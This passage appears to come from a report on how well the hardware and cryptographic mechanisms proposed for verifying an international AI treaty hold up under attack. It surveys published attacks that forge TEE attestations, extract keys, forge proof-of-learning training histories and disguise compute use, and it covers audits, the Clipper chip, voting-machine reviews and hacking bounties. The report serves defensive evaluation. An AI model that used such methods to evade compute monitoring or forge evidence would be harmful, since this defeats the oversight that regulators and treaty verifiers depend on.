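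A TEE can therefore meet its specification and still fail as a treaty verification tool. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls this kind of key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" in an international treaty. She wrote the essay during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted such a treaty, but her point about access doesn't depend on supporting a treaty.

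A verifier also cannot rely on the usual signs that a product is secure. The processor in the TEE.fail attack reported the highest trust status, and the CVE catalogue would not include an attack that the maker declined to list. Waiting for an update won't help, because Intel has indicated that updates cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

A reviewer can find this mismatch without a laboratory by comparing the maker's published exclusions with the proposal's threat model. Besides physical access, the exclusions may cover side channels, which leak secrets through something incidental such as timing or power use. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, for example, places the side channels it discusses outside the SEV-SNP threat model. This exclusion matters if a verifier has promised to keep a prover's model confidential.

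Chip makers sometimes release fixes for attacks that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one attack as physical and outside the threat model but lists updates against it for several generations of server processors. A government that buys many servers could reasonably press for more such fixes, at least where the weakness is in firmware.

### Attacks through software alone

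Some attacks don't require anyone to open the server. Researchers at ETH Zurich found one, called Fabricked, that exploits how AMD's processors route data internally. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations. It works through the motherboard's start-up firmware, which AMD's threat model already treats as untrusted. AMD accepted the report, assigned a CVE and issued a patch. A later attack on the same routing system, *Mior* (2026), also forges attestations. A prover has the access it requires, which according to Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* is control of the start-up firmware and of the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines.

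Patches protect a verifier only if the verifier can tell whether the prover installed them. AMD's server processors sign each attestation with a key that depends on the firmware version, so a machine running old firmware should not be able to pass as an updated one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind those keys from one generation of these processors, using only software. Anyone with that secret can derive the key for any firmware version, so an attestation from that generation is no longer good evidence that the firmware is up to date.

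### Forged records of training

Academics have also broken proof-of-learning, a verification scheme that doesn't rely on special hardware. It is a way for a prover to show that it trained a model as declared. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model. During training, the prover regularly saves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), along with the data and settings used since the last save. The verifier reruns the training between some of the saves and compares the results with the saved weights.

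Rounding differences usually prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts an interval if the distance *d*(*W*, *W*′) between the saved weights *W* and the rerun's weights *W*′ is no more than a tolerance *δ*. To save work, the verifier reruns only the intervals in which the weights changed most. The designers argued from experiments that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model honestly.

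That argument lasted about a year, until Zhang, Liu and colleagues published *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022). They started from a finished model and constructed a false history that the verifier accepted, using much less computation than training. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including some of the original designers, found that these forgeries were hard to reproduce or failed once the verifier changed its settings. They built forgeries that needed less computation and worked across settings by exploiting the tolerance and the predictable choice of intervals. They concluded that proving such a scheme secure would require first solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn.

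The first attackers considered a thief claiming someone else's model. A prover under a treaty would have a slightly different goal, such as forging an innocent training history for a model that used forbidden data or too much computing power. The forgeries are still a serious warning, because they show that a plausible history can be made after the fact.

Reviewers should scrutinize any tolerance in a newer scheme. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, for example, accepts numerical agreement within a tolerance when a client reruns part of a model's work. A forger would have no such tolerance to exploit if outputs matched to the last bit, as they did in the inference experiments described earlier, but those experiments did not cover training.

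Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for tolerance and trust. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output while revealing nothing else about the model. Gloria Z notes that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. At three orders, a one-second answer would take about 17 minutes. Proofs of training are further off, and Ansari places them among the least mature of the mechanisms treaty verification needs most.

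### How well the defences have held up

The most direct defence is to repair the TEE, but researchers have already defeated or bypassed several repairs. In 2024 the KU Leuven team published BadRAM, an earlier attack on protected memory. KU Leuven says Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. According to a talk abstract on TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), Battering RAM then got past the firmware defences. AMD added a feature that hides encrypted data from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail reads the data from the memory connection instead.

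Intel suggested countering Battering RAM with a stronger mode that checks the integrity of memory cryptographically. DDRop reports that this mode would stop an attacker from tampering with other people's virtual machines, but not from forging the attestation of the attacker's own. This protection would help cloud customers a good deal but a verifier only a little, because the virtual machine the verifier needs to worry about belongs to the prover.

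A sealed enclosure is more promising against interposers, since those attacks all begin with opening the server. It would have to be in place before the prover received the machine, because a key extracted before the enclosure was fitted would keep working after the interposer was removed, and an inspector who opened the case later would find nothing wrong. Enclosures don't protect against the software attacks. The sealed systems proposed for AI chips are still mostly designs, so outside laboratories have had little to attack.

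Some TEE users have turned to evidence about where a processor is and who controls it. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from listed processors in places known to be secure. Intel has published a related scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ethereum essay, Intel had not released the tools for it, so this defence has no public test record either. If the operator is the prover, the statement also shows only that the processor is controlled by the party being checked. A verifier could adapt the idea by keeping its own list and adding each processor when it seals the enclosure.

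Combining several kinds of evidence reduces reliance on any one of them. Gloria Z proposes comparing attestations with power use, network traffic and recomputed samples, so that a cheater would have to keep a false account consistent across all of them. She also describes surprise tests that require a chip to do a quick calculation on a model that should be in its memory. A chip with something else loaded would respond too late.

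Some of this would be necessary even if nobody could break a TEE, because an attestation covers one virtual machine, and the same server could run a second one that the prover never declared. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second. If the prover secretly diverted 1% of that capacity, or 10^17 operations a second, it would reach 10^24 operations, a limit in the institute's draft treaty, in about 116 days.

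The Ethereum essay points out that when different operators recompute the same work, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But each operator that holds the prover's model could also leak it. A regime could therefore spread recomputation across rival states only if the prover accepted having its secrets on more machines.

Sensors outside the prover's control, such as a power meter or network tap that the verifier owns, don't depend on a secret inside the prover's server. No outsider appears to have published an attack on such a sensor built for AI verification. Software that recognises AI training from power and network data has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, but Ansari found no systematic test against deliberate disguise. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, but only against a power detector they had designed themselves. The lack of published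 outside attacks isn't evidence that these sensors are more secure than TEEs, because far more people have tried to attack TEEs.

### How researchers choose their targets

The researchers behind these attacks gain nothing from the success or failure of an AI treaty, but they do gain from publishing, and security conferences reward new attacks on widely used products. At least seven attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that needed no interposer became public in 2026. Four, Fabricked, *Mior*, *Staleus* (2026) and *BreakFAST* (2026), come from a single project. The others are Skyfall, Shen and Qin's key extraction, and StackWarp, which came from the CISPA research centre in Germany. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD began releasing updates against StackWarp in July 2025, six months before the details came out.

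A long list of attacks mainly shows that a product is worth studying. AMD's processors may be no weaker than a rival's that fewer people have examined. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so nobody can work out a success rate. Each published attack is still strong evidence that the attack is possible with the stated access, especially when the team releases code and others can repeat it. It is weaker evidence that someone could carry out the attack across a working data centre unnoticed, because researchers demonstrated these attacks in laboratories and on test networks.

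Academics who buy a server also can't test whether its maker would help a government cheat. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds the maker's certification keys could produce valid attestations without having the chip. A state that distrusts the maker's home country would want evidence about how the factory creates and stores those keys, which researchers can't get by attacking a finished processor.

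Governance prototypes are unattractive targets by comparison. Few exist, outsiders can't buy them, and breaking one would affect almost no users. Proof-of-learning was an exception because its designers published it at a leading security conference and anyone with ordinary computers could attack it. Designers who want the same attention could publish a complete specification with working code, and lend hardware to a laboratory that already has the equipment to attack it.

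## Commissioned reviews and what they found

Commissioned reviewers usually get the maker's design files, unlike academics who buy a server and attack it, but the client sets the scope and the deadline. Eight commissioned reviews have useful public records. Four covered server processors, and two covered an AI service that runs on such processors. In the other two, a government had to decide whether to trust a disputed device. None concerned AI verification, though the first six tested trusted execution environments (TEEs).

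### Cloud companies reviewing their suppliers

Google rents out virtual machines on AMD and Intel processors and tells customers that its own staff can't see inside them. That is true only if the chip makers' firmware is sound, so Google's security engineers have reviewed the firmware three times, and Microsoft's have reviewed it once. The chip makers supplied code, documents and their engineers' time for the reviews.

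*AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) examines the small separate processor that manages SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE. When Google released the report, Forshaw (2022) wrote that a flaw in this processor could compromise everything it manages. The team defeated SEV-SNP's protections in several ways. The most powerful attacks corrupted the table that records who owns each page of memory, which let a malicious host read a customer's data. AMD fixed the flaws and Google adopted the fixes. Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen add in *Security through collaboration* that AMD was working towards open-source firmware.

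Counts of the flaws vary. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* gives 19 for the AMD review. *Securing the Unseen*, a talk by Google's reviewers, gives more than 30 for the AMD review and the first Intel review together. That Intel review confirmed 10, which would make the total 29, so the two sources probably use slightly different definitions.

That first Intel review, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), examined version 1.0 of TDX before its release. Version 1.5 let a cloud company move a protected virtual machine between servers while it was running. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) examined that version, as did *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026),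 a review for Google.

| Review | Time | Access | Confirmed flaws | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP, by Google (2022) | Several months | Source code, documents, hardware | 19, by one press count | Physical attacks, known limits of the memory encryption |
| Intel TDX 1.0, by Google (2023) | 9 months | Source code and documents, but no test machines | 10 | Physical attacks, the program that signs attestations |
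| Intel TDX 1.5, by Microsoft with Intel (2024) | 4 months | Source code and documents, with an emulator | 6 | The start-up checker, the signing program |
| Intel TDX 1.5, by Google (2026) | 5 months | Source code, documents and a working machine | 5 | The start-up checker, the signing program, leaks through memory access patterns |

Google's 2023 review had the best timing, because Intel dealt with all ten issues before the processors went into production, including one that Intel scored at 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Intel also published the source code that Google's team had read, so other researchers could continue the work.

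The flaws in version 1.5 are more relevant to a verifier. Hania and colleagues found six, of which three broke TDX's central guarantees, and one let whoever ran the server forge an attestation. When a virtual machine moved, a helper program protected the data used for the machine's attestation, but that same data was the only basis for trusting the helper. Intel scored the flaw at 6.0 ("medium"). The standard scale lowers the score when an attacker needs an administrator's control of the machine, which a prover always has, so a verifier should rescore the flaws for its own purposes.

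Google's 2025 review found a flaw that gave the host complete control of a protected virtual machine. An attacker could use it after the machine had passed attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise*. The review also found four flaws that leaked confidential memory, and all five were in a product already on sale. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the review, mentions another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

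Intel had patched all five vulnerabilities by the time the report came out on 10 February 2026. That same day, Google Cloud told customers in its *Release notes* that a TDX firmware vulnerability was "being addressed", so a manufacturer's patch may not protect every machine right away. Swidowski and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against Google's customers.

Google and Intel knew about the flaws for months before the public did, which is normal for coordinated disclosure and protects customers in the cloud market. Under a verification treaty, however, a review by the prover's own staff would give the prover a private list of ways to cheat. The verifier would need its own reviewers, or at least a right to see the findings as soon as the prover does.

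### Two audits of WhatsApp's AI service

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. An AI model can't summarise encrypted messages, so Meta built Private Processing, which decrypts them only inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) on AMD processors and NVIDIA chips. Meta promises in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that even it cannot access them there. The audit of Private Processing may be the closest parallel to treaty verification among published audits, because the design has to be secure against the company that runs the machines.

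Meta hired two security companies to test WhatsApp's Private Processing service. Both public reports are dated 26 August 2025. The Trail of Bits report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), describes 12 engineer-weeks of work in February 2025: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. Six consultants had full access to the source code, documentation and working machines. They found 28 issues and rated eight as high severity. Trail of Bits wrote in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that these eight could have let attackers get around the service's privacy guarantees.

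Most of the serious flaws were in how Meta used the TEEs. A phone could accept an old attestation as a current one. It also did not properly check which firmware version the AMD processor was running. The service did not verify the attestations of the NVIDIA chips that ran the model. A system for checking AI clusters could easily contain the same mistakes, and attacking the processor alone would not reveal them.

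Trail of Bits returned in April and May and spent five engineer-days checking the repairs. By the end, Meta had resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. The four partly resolved issues included two of the eight serious ones.

One finding was that an attestation did not show whether the processor belonged to Meta, so someone who had extracted a key from another AMD processor might have been able to impersonate the service. Meta began recording each machine's identity when it first joined and publishing these records in an outside log. But nobody can tell from the log whether someone tampered with a processor before it joined. A verifier's list of approved chips would have the same gap unless the verifier sealed each machine before adding it.

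The other finding was that outsiders couldn't build identical copies of the programs that ran in the TEEs from public source code, though Meta planned to publish the finished programs. An attestation could therefore show them which program a machine was running, but not whether it matched the code they had reviewed. A verifier that approves software by its hash would also need to solve this problem.

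The second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025) reports 21 findings, 16 of which Meta fixed. The two companies sometimes rated the same weakness differently. For example, both found that proofs of which software Meta had approved did not expire. Bakos Lang and colleagues listed this among their three most notable findings, because an attacker could have kept using an old version with known flaws. Hess and colleagues rated it "informational", their lowest grade.

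Hiring two teams can also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If they work independently and find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the total is about *ab*/*m*. With 28 and 21 findings and, say, ten in common, the total would be about 59, of which the teams would have found 39. The real total would probably be higher, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Someone also has to match the two lists carefully, because the teams may divide one problem into different numbers of findings.

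The companies differed most on physical attacks. Hess and colleagues assumed an attacker inside Meta with physical access to the machines, but did not attempt any physical tampering. They recommended locked enclosures, numbered tamper-evident seals and switches that cut the power when someone opens a machine. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log included device identities, because such attacks seemed to need special tools, expertise and luck.

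TEE.fail, published later that year, showed how cheap such attacks could be. The auditors' judgement may still be fair when the attacker is one dishonest employee in a guarded building, but not when the attacker is the prover. Logging device identities doesn't help if the prover attacks a machine that is already in the log. Hess and colleagues had also advised Meta to use newer AMD processors, because researchers had published voltage attacks on the two previous generations. That was sensible, but the newer processors use DDR5 memory, which TEE.fail can read.

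### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority decrypt them. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was secret, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. The government therefore chose five outside experts, gave them access to the classified design and promised they could report their findings publicly.

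In July 1993, Brickell, Denning and colleagues published *SKIPJACK Review*, which found no significant risk that someone would break the Skipjack cipher through a shortcut, or by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years. Skipjack had 80-bit keys and the existing standard had 56-bit keys, so there were 2^24 times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, trying them all would become as cheap as it was for the existing standard in 1993 after 24 halvings, or 36 years. The reviewers had only weeks and relied partly on the National Security Agency's own evaluation, but their verdict on the cipher held up well. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic cryptographers found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds but not on the full cipher.

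A flaw in another part of the system embarrassed the government. Each encrypted call carried a field that let police recover the key, and the receiving chip checked that the field was valid before decrypting the call. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype device that used the same system. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he showed that users could create a false field that passed the check, which let them keep the strong encryption while shutting out the police.

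The check used a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. Finding a false field that passed took about 42 minutes on average with the prototype. With a 32-bit check, it would have taken more than five years at the same speed. In AI verification terms, the police were the verifier, and Blaze had found a quick attack for the prover.

This flaw lay outside the five experts' report, which covered only the cipher. They said that the security of the whole system also mattered and promised a second report on it, which does not appear to have been published. Their finding on the cipher was correct, but it helped support the government's much broader decision to adopt the standard in February 1994. Blaze's result became public that June.

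### California's voting machines

In 2007, Debra Bowen, California's chief election official, ordered a new review of electronic voting machines the state had already approved. The state hired the University of California, where computer scientists Matt Bishop, at Davis, and David Wagner, at Berkeley, led the work. Some teams studied the source code and documents for systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, while red teams attacked the equipment.

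The work took about two months. The teams found serious weaknesses in all three systems, including ways to alter votes, and the state published their reports with the sensitive details removed. On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from all three and reapproved them with conditions. Most polling places could have only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine, mainly for voters with disabilities, and officials had to count every vote cast on those machines by hand. Hart's system could remain in wider use under tighter security rules.

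These flaws were well within the scope of the checks the state had already relied on, yet earlier testers had found the same products acceptable. Bowen's review differed by giving both the source code and the equipment to people who were trying to break the machines.

### The objection to laboratory conditions

The manufacturers said the California tests were unrealistic. Sequoia complained that experts had worked in a laboratory for weeks with unrestricted access to the machines and code. They did not have to get past poll workers, locks or seals, or avoid being noticed on election day.

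In his overview of the red-team results, Bishop replied that the teams had too little time, so their findings were a lower limit on what an attacker could do. A real attacker might be an insider and might have months to prepare. The reviewers also had no reason to assume the design would stay secret as long as the machines were in use.

The manufacturers had a point, because a laboratory attack shows that a weakness exists but not how often someone could exploit it in a busy polling place. The delay in Blaze's attack, for instance, made it impractical for ordinary telephone calls, though much less so for stored files or email. But if a manufacturer relies on locks and seals for security, someone has to make sure that they are present and work. California's conditions did part of this by making security practices mandatory.

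The laboratory is often the more realistic setting for AI verification, because the prover owns both the machines and the building. The manufacturers' argument is stronger once inspectors have sealed the machines, but then reviewers should attack the sealed machines.

### Flaws outside the scope

The Clipper case suggests that reviewers miss flaws mainly because nobody asked them to look in the right place. The processor reviews also support this. Cohen and colleagues left out the predictability of AMD's memory encryption, which TEE.fail later exploited. Aktas and colleagues noted in 2023 that TDX did not protect against someone physically replaying old memory contents, the class of weakness behind DDRop. Reviewers had identified both gaps years before other researchers built cheap attacks on them.

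A more important gap for a verifier is that all three TDX reviews excluded the program that signs attestations. TDX collects the evidence about a virtual machine, but this separate program, protected by Intel's older TEE, SGX, signs it in the last step. WireTap and TEE.fail both forged attestations that depended on SGX keys. A verifier who read only the reviews' conclusions might wrongly think that all three had covered the whole process.

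The three teams also lacked MCHECK's source code or left it out of their reviews. MCHECK checks a server's settings before TDX starts, and Aktas and colleagues warned that a flaw in it could compromise everything that starts afterwards. Anyone relying on TDX is trusting Intel's own testing to rule out such a flaw.

Hania and colleagues reviewed most of the code in TDX 1.5, concentrating on the features for moving virtual machines between hosts. A year later, Google's team concentrated on much the same features and found five more vulnerabilities. Some of the code may have changed in between, but the first review clearly left more to find. The new features contributed to the 34,862 lines of code added since version 1.0, and four months is a short time to understand how all of that code could fail.

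In 2022 Google's reviewers found that AMD's firmware placed too much trust in the system that routes data inside the processor. AMD responded by making the firmware check that the routing layout was locked. The later Fabricked attack exploited the same routing system in a different way. Uko reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* that AMD's patches for the attack covered three generations of processor, including the one Google had reviewed.

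A review lowers the risk in the parts it covers without removing it, and leaves the risk elsewhere unchanged. The verifier should therefore copy every exclusion into its list of assumptions and find somebody to test each one. Hess and colleagues make this easy by listing what they did not review, including physical tampering, the outside companies that relayed messages and kept the logs, and AMD's and NVIDIA's own firmware.

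### What access adds

Source code and design documents probably make reviewers faster, although nobody ran the same review with and without them. Google's reviewers used both to find one of the AMD flaws. They saw in a diagram of a memory page's permitted states that a malicious host might change a page while the firmware was still using it, then searched the code for a place where this could happen. An outsider with only a finished processor would have had to discover the problem by experiment.

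Access to design documents may matter most for finding logic errors. Only two of the ten issues that Aktas and colleagues confirmed involved unsafe memory handling, which automated tools are often good at finding. Most came from complicated features interacting in ways the designers had not expected.

Working hardware also helps reviewers. Aktas and colleagues had no test machines, so they left malicious hardware out of their review. Microsoft's team wrote an emulator that ran the TDX firmware on ordinary computers, and later released it for others to use. Google's second Intel team had a real machine, which let them try unusual cases and build working demonstrations. Some reviews of TEE-based services rely mainly on live tests. NCC Group (2025), for example, tested Google's Confidential Space mostly in a production environment and reviewed the source code of one part, the launcher.

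Blaze's work shows that full access isn't always necessary. He found a weakness without knowing the secret cipher, because the flaw was in how the device checked a field it received. An organisation that can't get a maker's source code can still learn a good deal by giving an outsider a prototype and an accurate description of what the prototype is supposed to prevent.

### When findings change a decision

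California's review seems to support the idea that findings change a decision only when the commissioner has committed itself in advance. Bowen had published criteria for the review and had the legal power to withdraw approval. State law required six months' notice before an election, and the presidential primary was on 5 February 2008, so she had to decide by early August 2007 and the manufacturers could not delay the outcome by asking for another round of tests.

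The White House had promised to let the Clipper experts speak publicly but had not said what finding would make it change or abandon the chip. It adopted the standard without the promised report on the whole system. When Blaze's result came out, the National Security Agency played down its importance, saying that people had easier ways to avoid the police. The chip failed mostly because of public opposition and a lack of buyers.

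Two cases can't establish a rule, though, and Bowen might have acted the same way without a prior commitment, since she had campaigned on the security of voting machines. California had both advance commitments and a willing decision-maker, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Meta and the chip makers also made many changes without publishing any such commitment. Intel patched all the vulnerabilities from the 2025 review, and Meta fixed or partly fixed every serious issue that Trail of Bits reported. But these repairs helped the companies sell or launch products they already wanted. Meta was less willing to accept a fix that hurt performance. It kept a version of one encryption library with a known low-severity flaw, partly because the latest version was much slower.

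A prior commitment is therefore probably most valuable when the right response might be to reject the design, and least necessary when the design only needs repairs. A governance organisation that has spent years promoting a verification proposal would find rejection hard to accept. California's legal deadline made delay difficult, but an organisation without a legal deadline would have to set its own before seeing the results.

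## Open challenges and bounties

Open challenges and bug bounties can attract specialists whom the organiser has never heard of, whereas an organisation that commissions a review has to know whom to hire. They also cost little in prize money if every attempt fails.

None of the contests below tested an AI verification system. Two tested hardware protections like those that verification proposals rely on. In several others, the rules affected the outcome more than the target's quality did.

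### Experimental processors over the internet

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its first bug bounty, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), from July to October 2020. Entrants tried to break experimental processors designed to stop attackers from exploiting faulty software. The design teams had no finished chips yet, so they reproduced their processors on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that O'Gara and colleagues suggest for early tests of AI hardware. Entrants accessed these processors through Amazon's cloud.

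DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours looking for flaws. They found ten valid ones, seven critical and three of high severity. That is about 1,300 hours per flaw, or eight months of full-time work for one person. The average researcher spent about 22 hours.

DARPA supplied programs with deliberate faults for entrants to exploit, but most of the valid reports came from another task, in which entrants could write any program whose fault let an attacker do something the processor's designers claimed was impossible. That task is a good model for a verification challenge because it invites people to disprove the claim in ways the organiser may not have thought of. Most of the critical flaws arose where hardware, firmware and operating system interacted. Similarly, most of the flaws in Google's first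 Intel review came from interactions between features.

Synack, the security company that ran the contest, published one entrant's account, *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA's hardware bug*. He reported four flaws in Sanctum, a design from MIT, and two ways around CHERI, a design from the research institute SRI International and the University of Cambridge. If DARPA counted each of these separately, he found six of the ten flaws.

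Sanctum is the design closest to a TEE. It is meant to protect a program even from someone who controls the operating system, as a prover would. The entrant began by reading the code its designers had published, and his first attack extracted a protected program's memory. He had joined Synack only that summer, and his earlier hardware research included breaking into Blu-ray players at college, so an organisation drawing up a shortlist of auditors could easily have missed him.

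Nobody broke Morpheus, the University of Michigan's chip, which keeps changing its encryption so that whatever an attacker learns soon goes out of date. RISC-V International, an industry body, announced that more than 500 researchers had failed to hack the "unhackable" chip. But they had only remote access, and DARPA was testing defences against attacks made through software. Nobody could open a machine or fit an interposer, as a prover could. DARPA's announcement also gives only the total hours for all the designs, so researchers may have spent thousands of hours on Morpheus or far fewer.

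The design teams fixed some of the flaws during the contest, and the entrants checked the fixes. The announcement says there were four fixes, while DARPA's programme website says three. The teams were to deal with the remaining flaws in the next phase of the research.

DARPA released the remote-testing platform as open source in June 2021 (DARPA, 2021). An organisation with an early design for a hardware-enabled mechanism could use a similar platform to let outsiders attack the design's logic before a manufacturer commits to making the chip. It would still need another way to test the design against physical attacks.

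### A one-dollar chip with a secret inside

In 2024, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, ran a challenge focused on physical access to its RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple chip for running devices) that costs about $1. The chip has Secure Boot, memory for storing keys, and circuits that try to detect anyone disturbing its power supply. An AI chip is far more complicated, but the challenge tested how hard it is for someone holding a chip to get a secret out of it, which could not be settled on paper in the location example.

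In August 2024, Raspberry Pi launched a hacking contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference where 30,000 attendees received a badge containing the target chip. Entrants had to get past Secure Boot and read a 128-bit number in the chip's protected memory. The prize was $10,000, and the contest was to last a month. Hackaday (2024) reported when the contest opened that the security company Hextree had already audited the chip.

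Nobody won. Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. The company noted in *30,000 badges and still no hack?* that the security was still unbroken. One reader commented that he hadn't wanted to make irreversible changes to his badge and couldn't buy a separate board in the United States until the previous week. He wondered whether others had the same problem, in which case few people might have tried.

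Raspberry Pi's RP2350 hacking challenge had four valid entries by the end of December, according to the company's *Security through transparency*. The company had also hired Hextree to attack the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* (2025) says this was to ensure some useful results in January. Hextree found a fifth weakness.

| Finder | Class of weakness | Access needed | Remedy |
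|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Power fault that corrupts security settings | The chip's power connection | New version of the chip |
| Marius Muench | Voltage fault in the start-up software | The chip's power supply | A setting on existing chips, and the new version |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser fault in the signature check | The exposed back of the silicon, and a custom laser built on a limited budget | New version of the chip |
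| IOActive, a security company | Stored data visible under an ion beam | Specialist laboratory equipment, at significant expense | Store secrets in a coded form |
| Hextree, under contract | Electromagnetic faults in the memory lock | A coil placed on the chip | Turn off USB updates on existing chips, or use the new version |

All five attacks need physical access to the chip. IOActive's was incomplete, because it could read only a combined value for each pair of stored bits, but Raspberry Pi accepted it. The rules had promised a single $20,000 prize for the best attack, but the company paid each of the four entrants the full amount. It spent $80,000 on prizes, plus Hextree's fee.

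The company spent that money well. It wrote that it had overestimated how well its glitch detector worked, how hard it was to cause several faults in a row, and how costly and complex laser attacks were. Reviewers working only on paper could only have guessed at these errors. The winners and Hextree also published a joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), so that other chip designers can learn from the same mistakes.

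The repairs took longer. About a year after the chip's launch, Raspberry Pi announced a new version in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* that fixed every weakness in the table except IOActive's. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew its remaining stock, but by then it had sold more than half a million boards with the RP2350. If those chips had been protecting keys for a verification regime, inspectors would have had to replace them or accept the risk.

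Another attack followed these five. In September 2026, about 21 months after the contest closed, Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) reported that Donjon, the security laboratory of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, had used a laser to read the same secret. Hackaday doesn't say which version of the chip Donjon attacked, so the attack may or may not affect the repaired one.

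Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) set sensible rules for judging. There were three judges, and the one independent judge had the final say in any disagreement. Employees, contractors and their families could not enter. The rules also let the company change or cancel the challenge without notice. Raspberry Pi used this power generously, but another organiser could use it to avoid paying.

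Raspberry Pi barred residents of several countries, including Russia and Iran, from its challenge because of sanctions and export controls. This rule would need more thought in a treaty between rival states, because the experts most eager to break the verification system may live in a country that the organiser's lawyers want to exclude.

### Removing a defence to help the attackers

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi began a second challenge, this time on side channels. The target was the software that decrypts a customer's program when the chip starts. An attacker who records the chip's power use hundreds of thousands of times may be able to work out the key, and the company had designed the software to prevent this. It offered $20,000 to the first person or team to recover the key.

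For its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2025), Raspberry Pi helped entrants by publishing the source code, a report on how it had hardened the code, and an example program that made measurements easier. The rules exclude some methods that had worked in the first round, including reading the stored key directly with laboratory imaging. Excluding them makes sense for testing one component, but a real attacker could still use them. If nobody won, the company could say that its software had resisted side-channel attacks, but not that its customers' programs were safe.

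No one had won Raspberry Pi's challenge after three months, but several teams and individuals were working on it and had told the company they were making progress, according to an update in *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025).

After nearly six months without a winner, Raspberry Pi made the target easier. The software's two main defences were splitting secret values into random parts and shuffling the order of its operations. The company removed the shuffling and said that anyone who broke the remaining defences would win (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). It added an emulator for people without laboratory equipment and asked anyone with a partial result to get in touch. It also reported that power measurements could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, but had not helped it recover a realistic key. It later moved the deadline to 31 October 2026.

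Removing one defence at a time shows how much each one contributes. If nobody breaks a system with two layers, the organiser doesn't know whether both are strong or only one is. A verifier could test a sealed server this way by having some entrants attack it with the seal intact and others start with the case already open. If the second group extracted the attestation key in an afternoon, the verifier would know that the key's protection depended on the seal.

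### Rules that decide the outcome

In September 2000, a music industry group called the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) held a public challenge to test ways of preventing piracy. Its member companies wanted recordings to carry watermarks, hidden signals that a player could detect. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu et al., 2001) describes the challenge, in which entrants tried to defeat four watermarking technologies and two other security technologies without any documentation of how they worked. The researchers, from Princeton, Rice and Xerox, still reported defeating all four watermarks.

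Entrants had to keep their results secret to collect the cash prize, according to Slashdot (2001). Edward Felten's team turned down the money so that it could publish. On 9 April 2001, shortly before the team was due to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh, SDMI's lawyer wrote to Felten. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes the letter, which warned that disclosing anything learned from the challenge could expose the researchers to legal action under US copyright law. The letter relied on a click-through agreement that entrants had to accept to take part.

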